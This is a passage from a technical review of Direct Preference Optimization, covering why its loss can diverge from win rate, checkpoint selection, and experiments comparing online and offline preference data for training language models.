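| Target | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.0004% | 0.636 | 55.4% | 0.62 |
| T at one half | 36.6% | 13.4% | 50% | 0.650 | 27.9% | −4.95 |
| T at 90% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 0.655 | 6.0% | −10.33 |

The model that gives T half the time achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in loss, about 0.04 out of 0.06. But its win rate drops from 50% to 28%, and J, the objective from which DPO was derived, falls sharply.

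Comparisons of G with F make up about half of all draws, and predicting them correctly lowers the loss by 0.055. (Nearly all the other draws pair a response with itself, where the loss is always log 2.) The model gives T a 99.9% chance of beating G, which is absurd, but T appears in only 0.2% of pairs, and the wrong predictions there add back only 0.013. Raising T from 50% to 90% adds only 0.004 more, because the loss from a wrong prediction grows roughly with the logarithm of the odds.

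A finite validation set can hide the problem. There is a 37% chance that T never appears among 500 held-out pairs, and if it doesn't, the model that gives T half the time has exactly the same validation loss as the target.

The loss is compatible with this model, as it was with those that favoured the unseen response U. But training reaches this model only if the parameters that separate G from F also raise T.

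The problem with this model would show up on fresh samples. The same loss rises from 0.69 to 3.8 when each pair has one response from the trained model and one from the starting model.

### How far apart the two evaluations can be

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a general bound on this kind of gap. The paper is about audits of whether a model follows its stated principles. A model may answer an unclear request, refuse it or ask a question, and an auditor cannot tell from a fixed set of candidate answers how often the model does each.

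Let ℓ(x, y) be a score for how bad response y is, between 0 and L_max. Let R_gen be its average over the model's own responses and R_fixed its average over responses from a fixed distribution q, with the same prompts in both cases. Then

|R_gen − R_fixed| ≤ 2 L_max · TV(π_θ, q).

TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, averaged over prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no response in common.

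The factor of 2 is unnecessary for scores that are never negative, and the example with G, F and T reaches the tighter bound exactly. Let ℓ be 1 for T and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in an audit of the starting model's responses is 0.1%, but the trained model fails half the time. The gap is 0.499, which equals the total variation distance between the two models.

If q is the starting model, the distance is zero before training, so the fixed audit is accurate. A small KL divergence keeps the distance small, because TV is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. A divergence of 0.02, for example, guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. Over long responses, however, modest differences per token add up and quickly bring the distance close to its maximum of 1. Suppose two models each write 500 independent binary tokens, one choosing the first option with probability 0.5 each time and the other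 with probability 0.6. The distance between their full responses is about 0.98, so the bound allows almost any gap.

An audit can be right even when the distance is large, since two models can phrase things differently and be equally harmless. The bound also does not apply directly to the DPO loss, which has no upper limit and changes with the model being evaluated.

### Why win rate is the natural standard

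Zhang and Ranganath defend the standard by which 28% is a bad result, which might otherwise seem chosen to make DPO look bad. They start from two conditions on any score for a model. The score may depend on the prompts, the judges' preferences and an opponent, which they call the anchor.

*Preference-consistency* applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt, the model always gives response y and the anchor always gives y₀. It requires the score to be h(p(y ≻ y₀)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a model scores higher when its response is more likely to be preferred to y₀.

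*Prevalence-consistency* requires each comparison to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors.

Together, these conditions leave only one kind of score:

E_x E_{y∼π} E_{y₀∼anchor} [ h( p(y ≻ y₀) ) ].

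The proof splits each distribution into single prompts and single responses. Prevalence-consistency determines how to add up these pieces, and preference-consistency determines the value of each. Zhang and Ranganath call the result the *h-win rate*. If h leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h is the inverse sigmoid and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, it is the model's average reward minus the anchor's.

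A model may almost never produce the responses in the stored pairs, so its accuracy at ranking those pairs is not an h-win rate.

An objective has *win-rate correspondence* if every improvement in it improves the h-win rate. DPO lacks this property. In the favourable case, the target distribution minimises DPO's loss, but a model with a lower loss may still behave less like the target than a model with a higher one.

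### Fresh samples remove only part of the mismatch

The old data are one reason DPO lacks win-rate correspondence. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO would still lack it with fully online data, where one response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from the anchor.

The example has a best, a middle and a worst response. The best beats the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 60% of the time. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, β = 1, and the starting model is the anchor. The table reports each model's results on fresh responses sampled from that model.

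| Model | Best | Middle | Worst | Online DPO loss | Win rate | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.588 | 69.3% | 0.874 |
| Model 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.638 | 70.8% | 0.863 |
| Model 3 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 50.9% | 0.023 |
| Model 4 | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 77.9% | 1.518 |

Model 1 has a lower loss than Model 2, but it wins less often and has moved further from the starting model, so it is worse on both terms of the KL-penalised objective.

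Model 4 wins far more often than Model 3 but has a much higher loss. The losses and win rates here are calculated from the paper's stated probabilities; they differ from its printed figures but put the two models in the same order. Model 4's large shift from the starting model does not explain the conflict, because its J is still higher than Model 3's, at 0.56 against 0.48.

Model 4's loss is high because it has almost stopped giving the middle response. Its implicit rewards therefore imply that the worst response beats the middle one more than 99% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. This error adds a lot to the loss whenever the worst response from the model is compared with the middle response from the anchor. But the model still behaves well, because it usually gives the best response.

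The DPO loss measures how well a model's implicit rewards predict which of two responses wins, while the win rate measures how often the model's own response wins. A model can therefore give excellent answers and still predict badly. Even if its predicted probabilities were exactly right, the loss would not be equivalent to the win rate, because one-sided comparisons have a lower expected loss than close ones. The loss therefore also changes with the mix of comparisons in the data.

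Practical online DPO methods do not differentiate through the sampling step, so training does not push the model towards generating easy comparisons to lower the loss. These methods can still converge to the right target. But the counterexample shows that, even with fresh data, the loss is not a reliable way to measure progress or choose between two models.

### Whether the two conditions are compelling

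Preference-consistency excludes information that people may care about. Suppose three quarters of users value response y at 1 more than y₀, and the rest value it at 6 less. If each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, y wins about 55% of the time, although it lowers average utility by 0.75. In another population, where everyone values y at 0.2 more than y₀, y also wins about 55% of the time but raises average utility. Any preference-consistent score must treat the two cases alike.

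Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss of information can be large. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about half the sharpness of users' choices. At a sharpness of 10, this means some populations would get at most about a fifth of the average utility that the best model could provide. Win rate may be the right score when only preference data is available, but that data can still be insufficient for finding a model with high average utility.

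The conditions also allow different choices of h, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the anchor's responses always have reward 0. A model whose responses always have reward 1 wins against it 73% of the time. A second model gives a response with reward 2 nine times in ten and a disastrous one with reward −20 the rest of the time. It wins 79% of the time, but its average reward is −0.2, compared with 1 for the first model. Win rate and average reward both satisfy the two conditions. Someone worried about rare disasters should prefer average reward or an even stricter measure.

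The requirement that scores add up across a model's responses is more contestable, because it means that variety cannot have any value of its own. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two responses that people like almost equally and a third that they strongly dislike. Maximising reward makes the model give the slightly better response every time, while an ideal model might give the two good ones about equally often. No h-win rate can be higher for the second model, because a mix of responses never scores higher than the best response in it.

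J itself fails this standard because its KL penalty, which is partly meant to preserve variety, is not additive across responses in the required way.

These objections weaken the claim that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter. But they do little to justify using the DPO loss as an evaluation, because the model that gives T half the time is also worse on average reward and on J. A developer who rejects prevalence-consistency in order to reward variety still needs to know what the model now writes.

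### When the better objective is harder to optimise

If win rate is the goal, optimising it directly seems natural. RLHF does this, with a KL penalty and a particular choice of h. Zhang and Ranganath compared RLHF with DPO and with fine-tuning on preferred responses, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and two public dialogue datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's HH.

Zhang and Ranganath first fine-tuned the model on all the responses, both preferred and rejected. They then trained a judge model and used it to relabel every pair and to measure win rates. The judge agreed with the original labels only about 69% of the time, but that matters little because the experiment treats the judge's labels as the true preferences. With those preferences known, they could calculate the win rate that each method would reach with perfect optimisation.

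Like fine-tuning, DPO with a strong KL penalty performed about as predicted. DPO with a weak penalty fell short of its predicted performance, and RLHF fell well short. Errors in the reward model might explain the RLHF result, so a further experiment replaced the reward model with the judge itself.

| Dataset | Source of the training signal | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
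| HH | Learned reward model (RLHF) | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |
| HH | The judge itself | 42.0% | 55.1% | 50.3% | 48.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Learned reward model (RLHF) | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| OpenAssistant | The judge itself | 49.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 46.2% |

Perfect knowledge of the preferences made the results worse in every column. In five of the eight runs with the judge, the trained model scored below 50% against its starting model.

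Noise in the gradient is a likely cause. Ordinary RLHF scores only the new response, whereas the version with the judge also has to draw a response from the starting model for comparison. Adding this comparison to ordinary RLHF does not change the ideal solution, but when Zhang and Ranganath did so on HH at β = 0.001, the win rate fell from 70.5% to 51.8%. On OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, however, the noisier version did better, with a win rate of 73.1% against 66.7%.

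Across all the variants that optimise a win rate directly, a lower training loss went with a higher test win rate. Training loss predicted the win rate better than β or the source of the preference estimates did. One would expect this of a loss that averages over the model's own responses. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is better in theory than DPO, and DPO better than fine-tuning, but that the order is reversed for ease of optimisation.

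The experiment is small, with one model size and 100 prompts for each win rate. Better-tuned reinforcement learning might close much of the gap. The DPO runs selected checkpoints by validation loss, which may have held DPO back for the reason the theory gives. But the experiment shows that a well-chosen objective can give worse results than a flawed objective that is easier to minimise.

### Choosing a checkpoint

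During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to keep. In ordinary supervised learning they often choose the one with the lowest validation loss, but this is a poor rule for DPO.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as the model moved further from its starting point. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on stored pairs was strongly related to the win rate. The early peak is consistent with the gradient calculation, in which loss and win rate improve together at first and may then diverge, but it does not prove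 that the same mechanism caused the decline.

The same problem occurs with newer models. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at many combinations of learning rate and β. They scored each choice by its *regret*, from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst. Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on tests of fixed skills such as maths. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

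Part of this could be an artefact of β, which appears in the loss and changes its scale. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and overall performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. They trained once with each setting and compared the final models, so their results are more directly relevant to choosing settings than to choosing a checkpoint within a run.

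Another warning sign, which takes little compute to check, is that the preferred responses have become less probable than under the starting model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for an agent that uses software tools. It finds that this check was a better guide to checkpoints than accuracy or the gap between winner and loser. In the example with G, F and T, the check would catch the bad model, which gives G less often than the starting model does. It would also raise false alarms, because a correct update can make preferred responses less probable too.

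The more reliable method is to generate responses from each checkpoint on held-out prompts and have a judge compare them with the starting model's. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by something other than loss, and win rate is the obvious candidate. But win rate is only as good as the judge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that online DPO against a weak judge could produce win rates above 90% while average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Developers should therefore use a strong judge that did not supply the training labels, and test separately for lost abilities.

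Benchmark evaluation takes more compute than reading off a loss. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, it took about 3,400 GPU-hours on top of roughly 8,450 for training, though that included eleven benchmarks and two judges. They also found that developers can discard weak settings early, because benchmark rankings after about 30% of training had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ones.

A small sample is enough to detect a very bad model. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the 28% win rate of the model that gives T half the time would be clearly low. Distinguishing Model 1 (69.3%) from Model 2 (70.8%) would take several thousand prompts.

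## Experiments on why fresh samples help

Evaluating a model reliably requires fresh responses from it, but it is less obvious why training should require them too. In most reinforcement learning, the environment gives a true reward for each new action. In RLHF, however, a preference model fitted to the old comparisons usually scores the new responses, so fresh sampling adds no human judgments.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind investigated why fresh samples help. They compared online and offline training under controlled conditions and then tested five explanations for the difference. The models are small by current standards, but the design separates causes that most comparisons mix together.

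### The same loss with two sources of responses

The study uses four public datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels and relabelled every training pair with it. They then used this "golden" model in place of human preference, so they could measure success exactly.

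The model to be trained had 770 million parameters and had already been fine-tuned on both responses of every pair, which kept it close to the data at the start. The offline runs trained it on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss, while the online runs applied the same loss to pairs of responses it generated during training. A second preference model, also with 770 million parameters and trained on the same relabelled pairs, chose the winner of each new pair.

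Online training takes more compute than offline training, and the two move the model at different speeds. Tang and colleagues therefore compared models at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They measured each model's win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed strong opponent, which they had trained online with the golden judge itself.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally won more often at the same divergence. The difference at the peak was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues tried many learning rates, penalties and training lengths for it but used one setting for the online runs.

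### Coverage alone did not close the gap

An online run trains on responses from many successive versions of the model, so its data might simply cover a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair an online run generated, with the labels, and used the pairs as a fixed dataset.

Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting point and the same data give the same updates. Shuffling them keeps the coverage, but the pairs are no longer matched to the versions of the model that generated them. Training on the shuffled data worked little better than training on the original offline data and clearly worse than the online run.

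Performance dropped only when the order was heavily shuffled, so slightly out-of-date data seem to be good enough.

The shuffled and online runs differ only in the order of the data, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. Comparing the shuffled data with the original data is less clean because the labels came from different models. The golden judge labelled the original pairs, while the smaller and less accurate preference model labelled the shuffled ones. The worse labels could have hidden some benefit from better coverage.

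A simple calculation suggests why the order of training pairs might matter. In the softmax model with one parameter per response, where A has probability 90% and B 9.9%, an update that raises the log-odds of B against A by 1 moves 13% of the model's output away from A. The same update to two responses that each have probability 0.01% moves less than 0.01% of the output. Shuffling means the model trains early on pairs it will not write until much later, and late on pairs it has stopped writing. Fitting such pairs lowers the loss but may hardly change what the model writes. In a real model, shared parameters spread the effect of each update to other responses, which can help or hurt.

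On Chat Arena, unlike the other datasets, the shuffled data came close to the online result, so coverage may explain most of the gap there. Tang and colleagues do not establish why Chat Arena differs.

### Better responses and better classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training falls short because its responses are not good enough. They sampled both responses of each pair from the online runs' final models, which had very high win rates, and the golden judge labelled the pairs. Offline training on these data barely improved the starting model, even as the model moved further from it.

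They present this as a failure of the theory, which they read as predicting an improvement over whichever model supplied the data. The theory does not guarantee that improvement, because IPO's objective also includes the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, a data source with a divergence of more than 5 scores below zero on this objective, while the unchanged starting model scores at least zero. The solution may therefore lose to μ even with unlimited data. But this does not explain why the win rate stayed so low at larger divergences. Tang and colleagues suggest that the strong model's responses covered too little of the space, which fits the calculation above, because the pairs compared two responses that the starting model rarely wrote.

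The offline models classified preferences less accurately than dedicated preference models, but this probably doesn't explain why they wrote worse responses than the online models. The preference models reached about 70–90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline models peaked at about 70%. Among the offline runs, however, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. The online models wrote the best responses, yet their accuracy on the stored pairs was below the 50% expected from guessing.

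None of the trained models classified significantly better than chance, even on their own samples. An ideal IPO or DPO solution would rank its own responses correctly under Bradley–Terry preferences, so all of these models, including the successful ones, were far from ideal.

The log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell in every kind of run, most sharply in the offline runs, so likelihood displacement is not unique to fixed data. An online model can shift probability to better responses that it has just sampled, while an offline model has no such check on where the probability goes.

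*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar result with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. As offline training continued, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate against the starting model peaked and then declined. So the pattern is not specific to IPO or to the models Tang and colleagues used.

### A simpler loss and larger models

IPO and DPO both push down the probability of the rejected response, which might explain why offline training does worse than online training. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a "best-of-2" loss, which only fine-tunes the model on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on most tasks, but on Chat Arena offline training did as well, and slightly better at large divergences.

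With fine-tuning on winners, training on the shuffled online data matched the online run. Coverage therefore explains much more of the gap for this loss than for IPO. This is probably because fine-tuning makes the responses in the data more likely whatever order they come in, whereas a contrastive loss constrains only the relative probabilities of two responses. However, a developer cannot collect the shuffled dataset without first running the online method.

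Tang and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, larger models benefited much more from the shuffled data and performed nearly as well with it as with online training. The gap between ordinary offline data and online training also narrowed as models grew, but more slowly. The largest model tested had 11 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this gap would disappear at the size of current models.

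### Pairs that include the starting model's responses

The last experiment varied which models wrote the two responses in each pair. The original data stood in for pairs written by the starting model, because that model had learned to imitate both responses. The other datasets paired the starting model with the online model after 800 steps, the 800-step model with the 4,000-step model, or the 4,000-step model with itself. The golden judge labelled all of them.

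Offline training worked best when at least one response came from the starting model. Pairs from the 800-step and 4,000-step models did poorly, even though their responses were better and differed clearly from each other. Whether the original data or pairs from the starting and 800-step models worked better depended on the dataset.

This finding is more useful to developers than the general advice to train online. A fixed dataset of responses similar to the starting model's gives roughly the first step of an online run, but developers would have to sample again for the later steps.

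### Where the best responses lie

The main variable in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was how far the best responses were from the model's usual ones, which Tang and colleagues did not test. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues expected fresh samples to matter most when the highest-reward responses are ones the starting model rarely gives.

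The researchers began with a small problem in which each response was a string of ten tokens and the reward was known exactly, then trained language models with a reward that depended only on response length. They fitted a reward model to preference data, trained the language model against it with PPO, and varied how many responses they sampled before refreshing the batch. With larger batches, more of the updates used stale responses.

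| Task | Best response | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the starting model's output | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | Average length | Similar to the starting model's output | Little |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% cut short, 5% ordinary | Large gain |

Fresh samples helped when the best responses were unusual but made little difference when those responses were already common. The same pattern appeared with other training algorithms and in a comparison of DPO with fresh pairs, ordinary offline DPO and PPO. DPO with fresh pairs did best on Min Length and Skew Length, while all three methods did about equally well on Mode Length. A 1.4-billion-parameter model also reached higher rewards with fresher samples on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference task.

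Training still worked with some reuse of old samples. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because it limits updates from responses whose probability has changed too much. Tajwar and colleagues also tested an online best-of-N method, which fine-tunes on the best of several samples and has no such limit. It improved with two updates per batch but got worse when they reused the samples too often. This agrees with the partial-shuffling result in the DeepMind study.

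These results do not show that fresh sampling can find every rare response. The model can shorten its responses gradually until it reaches the optimum, because some responses in every batch are a little shorter than the rest. It can learn from these, write shorter responses and repeat the process. The model may not be able to approach C gradually in this way if C resembles nothing it usually writes.

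### When the model's own responses are worse data

Better responses from other sources can help a weak model more than fresh responses of its own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, they used either UltraFeedback's responses from other models or new responses from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both kinds.

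The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
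| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 improved more when trained on its own responses in every comparison. Zephyr did best when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second, scoring 14 points higher than with two rounds of its own responses. Phi-2 hardly improved on any data, so its better result with UltraFeedback is weak evidence that UltraFeedback suits it better.

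Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs varied data to learn what good answers look like, and can then improve by comparing good answers of its own. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish between making useful behaviour reachable and improving behaviour the model can already reach.

To separate variety from quality, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's raised it by 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round raised the win rate by 8.6 points with Llama-3's responses, 3.0 with more UltraFeedback and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses.

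In that second round, Zephyr's own responses had an advantage over Llama-3's only with the length correction. Without the correction, both models won about 37% of the time. So better responses account for much of the second-round gain, and this experiment gives only weak evidence that it also matters which model wrote them.

Sun and colleagues propose a way to predict, without training, whether a model's own responses or an existing dataset will make better training data. The test samples two responses per prompt from the model, compares each with two responses from the dataset, and selects whichever source wins more often. At the start, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own responses became the better training data, as the test predicts. After a round on its own responses,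 Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, but the test's prediction failed because UltraFeedback then gave the larger gain.

These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when good responses were rare, but two differences between the experiments could explain this. The length tasks had a gradual route to the best response, while a weak chat model may have none to an answer like GPT-4's. Sun and colleagues also refreshed the data only once, so the model had little time to follow such a route. Both findings can hold if sampling helps a model improve gradually towards rare good responses but is a poor way to find responses that the model essentially never gives.

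### Good preferred responses and useful differences

Response quality mattered more in Pan and colleagues' experiments than in the DeepMind study. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and ranked five responses per prompt with a large reward model. They then kept one response in each pair at a fixed rank and varied the rank of the other. The starting model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and these are the scores after training with about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts.

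| Preferred response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while varying the rejected response changed it by at most 2.9 points. Improving the preferred response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built datasets with nearly equal gaps. Better preferred responses still added 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the preferred responses identical and changed only the gap, the win rate differed by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

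The source of the pairs may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failed training on pairs from a strong model. In the DeepMind experiment, both responses came from the same strong model, which was far from the starting model, whereas the pairs here came from a wide mix of sources. The DeepMind pairs that compared the starting model with the 800-step model also contained many better responses, and training on them worked well. Higher quality appears to help when the pair still provides information about what the model currently writes.

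Pan and colleagues next mixed in rejected responses sampled from the model itself. When the preferred responses were good, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and making 20% on-policy raised it to 39.2%. When the preferred responses were poor, 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. They conclude that on-policy data amplify the benefit of good data but don't replace the need for them. Even so, the 4.9-point gain with good preferred responses is larger than any they got by changing the rank of the rejected response. Accuracy on the maths test GSM8K also rose slightly, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, fell by about two points.

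Drawing new rejected responses from the current model throughout training was less useful. With the best responses fixed as the preferred ones, this version of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8% from fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Compared with ordinary DPO on best-against-worst pairs, it gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about three on IFEval and four on TruthfulQA. This fits the paper's argument that such training nearly reduces to fine-tuning. In a fully online run, by contrast, a judge compares the model's own responses with one another.

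Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same Tülu model but found that the preferred responses need not be very good. They took each preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and each rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of using a judge to label the pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 dataset, with responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

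The model did not improve by imitating the preferred responses. In an earlier test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response generated by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B had an average score of 63.9 before training. Fine-tuning it on the remaining preferred responses lowered the score to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5.

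A test with bold headings shows the mechanism and its danger most clearly. Llama-3.2-3B initially used about 5.9 headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81 and turned almost every word into a heading. The model had learned to increase the number of headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example. When both responses in a pair had the same number of headings, the model continued to use about 6.

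Geng and colleagues' results contradict Pan and colleagues' argument that a model cannot be expected to become much better than the preferred responses it is trained on. DPO can extrapolate beyond its data, as in the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃.

The experimental results conflict less. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses helped until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, but made little difference beyond that. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' experiments may already have been larger than this, which would explain why widening them did so little. Both studies also found that low-quality preferred responses reduce the gains.

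The two studies disagree about what happens once the preferred responses are as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit, whereas Pan and colleagues saw the largest jump between their two highest ranks. This may be partly because Geng and colleagues' result is an average over eleven benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues' comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2. But training on the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 36.1, about the same as training on Pan and colleagues' best data. The studies also used different prompts and numbers of pairs, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

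Training made the model worse when the preferred responses came from Qwen's 72B model and the rejected ones from its 32B or 14B model. Both responses in each pair also became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses much better than the model's own. Noisy labels could also explain the decline, since the 72B model's response will often not be the better of two strong ones. The result resembles the DeepMind failure with pairs from the strongest model.

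Geng and colleagues showed that a pair can be useful when neither response comes from the model in training, provided that the difference between the two responses generalises. This does not show that fresh samples are unnecessary, because they did not compare their pairs with an online run, and online training might have improved the same model further.

### Offline training of research agents

Fresh samples cost the most for agents, which may need dozens of web searches to produce one response. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a research agent with 8 billion parameters. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

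Their alternative was entirely offline. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions by stronger models, then had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and the researchers used the two best and two worst for each task to build about 21,000 preference pairs.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B (online RL) |
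|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved all six of OffSeeker's scores. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. This supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that a strong research agent does not require online reinforcement learning. But we can't infer what online training would have added to OffSeeker, because WebExplorer had different data and training history.

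The effect of reinforcement learning seems to vary among the other agents in their comparison. It raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of WebSailor-v2, a 30B agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but slightly lowered DeepDive-9B's, from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker's success also fits the DeepMind findings better than its slogan suggests, since all its preference pairs came from the starting model, without a second round of sampling.

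### Fresh responses or a separate judge

Ordinary offline DPO differs from online training in the source of both its responses and its labels, and *Ultra-DPO* treats these two sources as independent choices. In the DeepMind study, the preference model that supplied the online labels became less accurate as the online model moved away from the original data.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) tests DPO without a learned judge. It applies DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, using a fixed number of evaluations by an oracle. Predictions are scored on how closely they match the true structure, where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 evaluations, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

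The online advantage here cannot come from a preference model's ability to generalise. But the task favours fresh samples more than RLHF usually does, because each new prediction receives a new, accurate score. The experiment also covers only one protein.

By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found in controlled experiments on language models that the explicit preference model was a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO beat offline DPO. Zhang therefore trains such a model first and gives its estimated win probabilities to an offline learner.

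The DeepMind results limit how much this explanation can account for. Offline training did worse in those experiments even though an explicit preference model had labelled the offline pairs too. That model, the golden judge, was larger and more accurate than the one that guided the online runs. But its labels recorded only which response won. Zhang's method also conveys how much better the winning response was, which reduces noise in the training signal, and the DeepMind experiments did not test the effect of adding that information.

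## Remedies that keep the existing labels

Several methods are designed to train a better model on existing comparisons, for developers who do not want to pay for a new dataset. Some change the weight of each pair, others penalise movement towards responses that the data do not cover, and a few weaken the starting model's influence on the solution. Some of these methods sample new responses during training, but none requires new comparisons from a judge.

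### The exact weight for a pair

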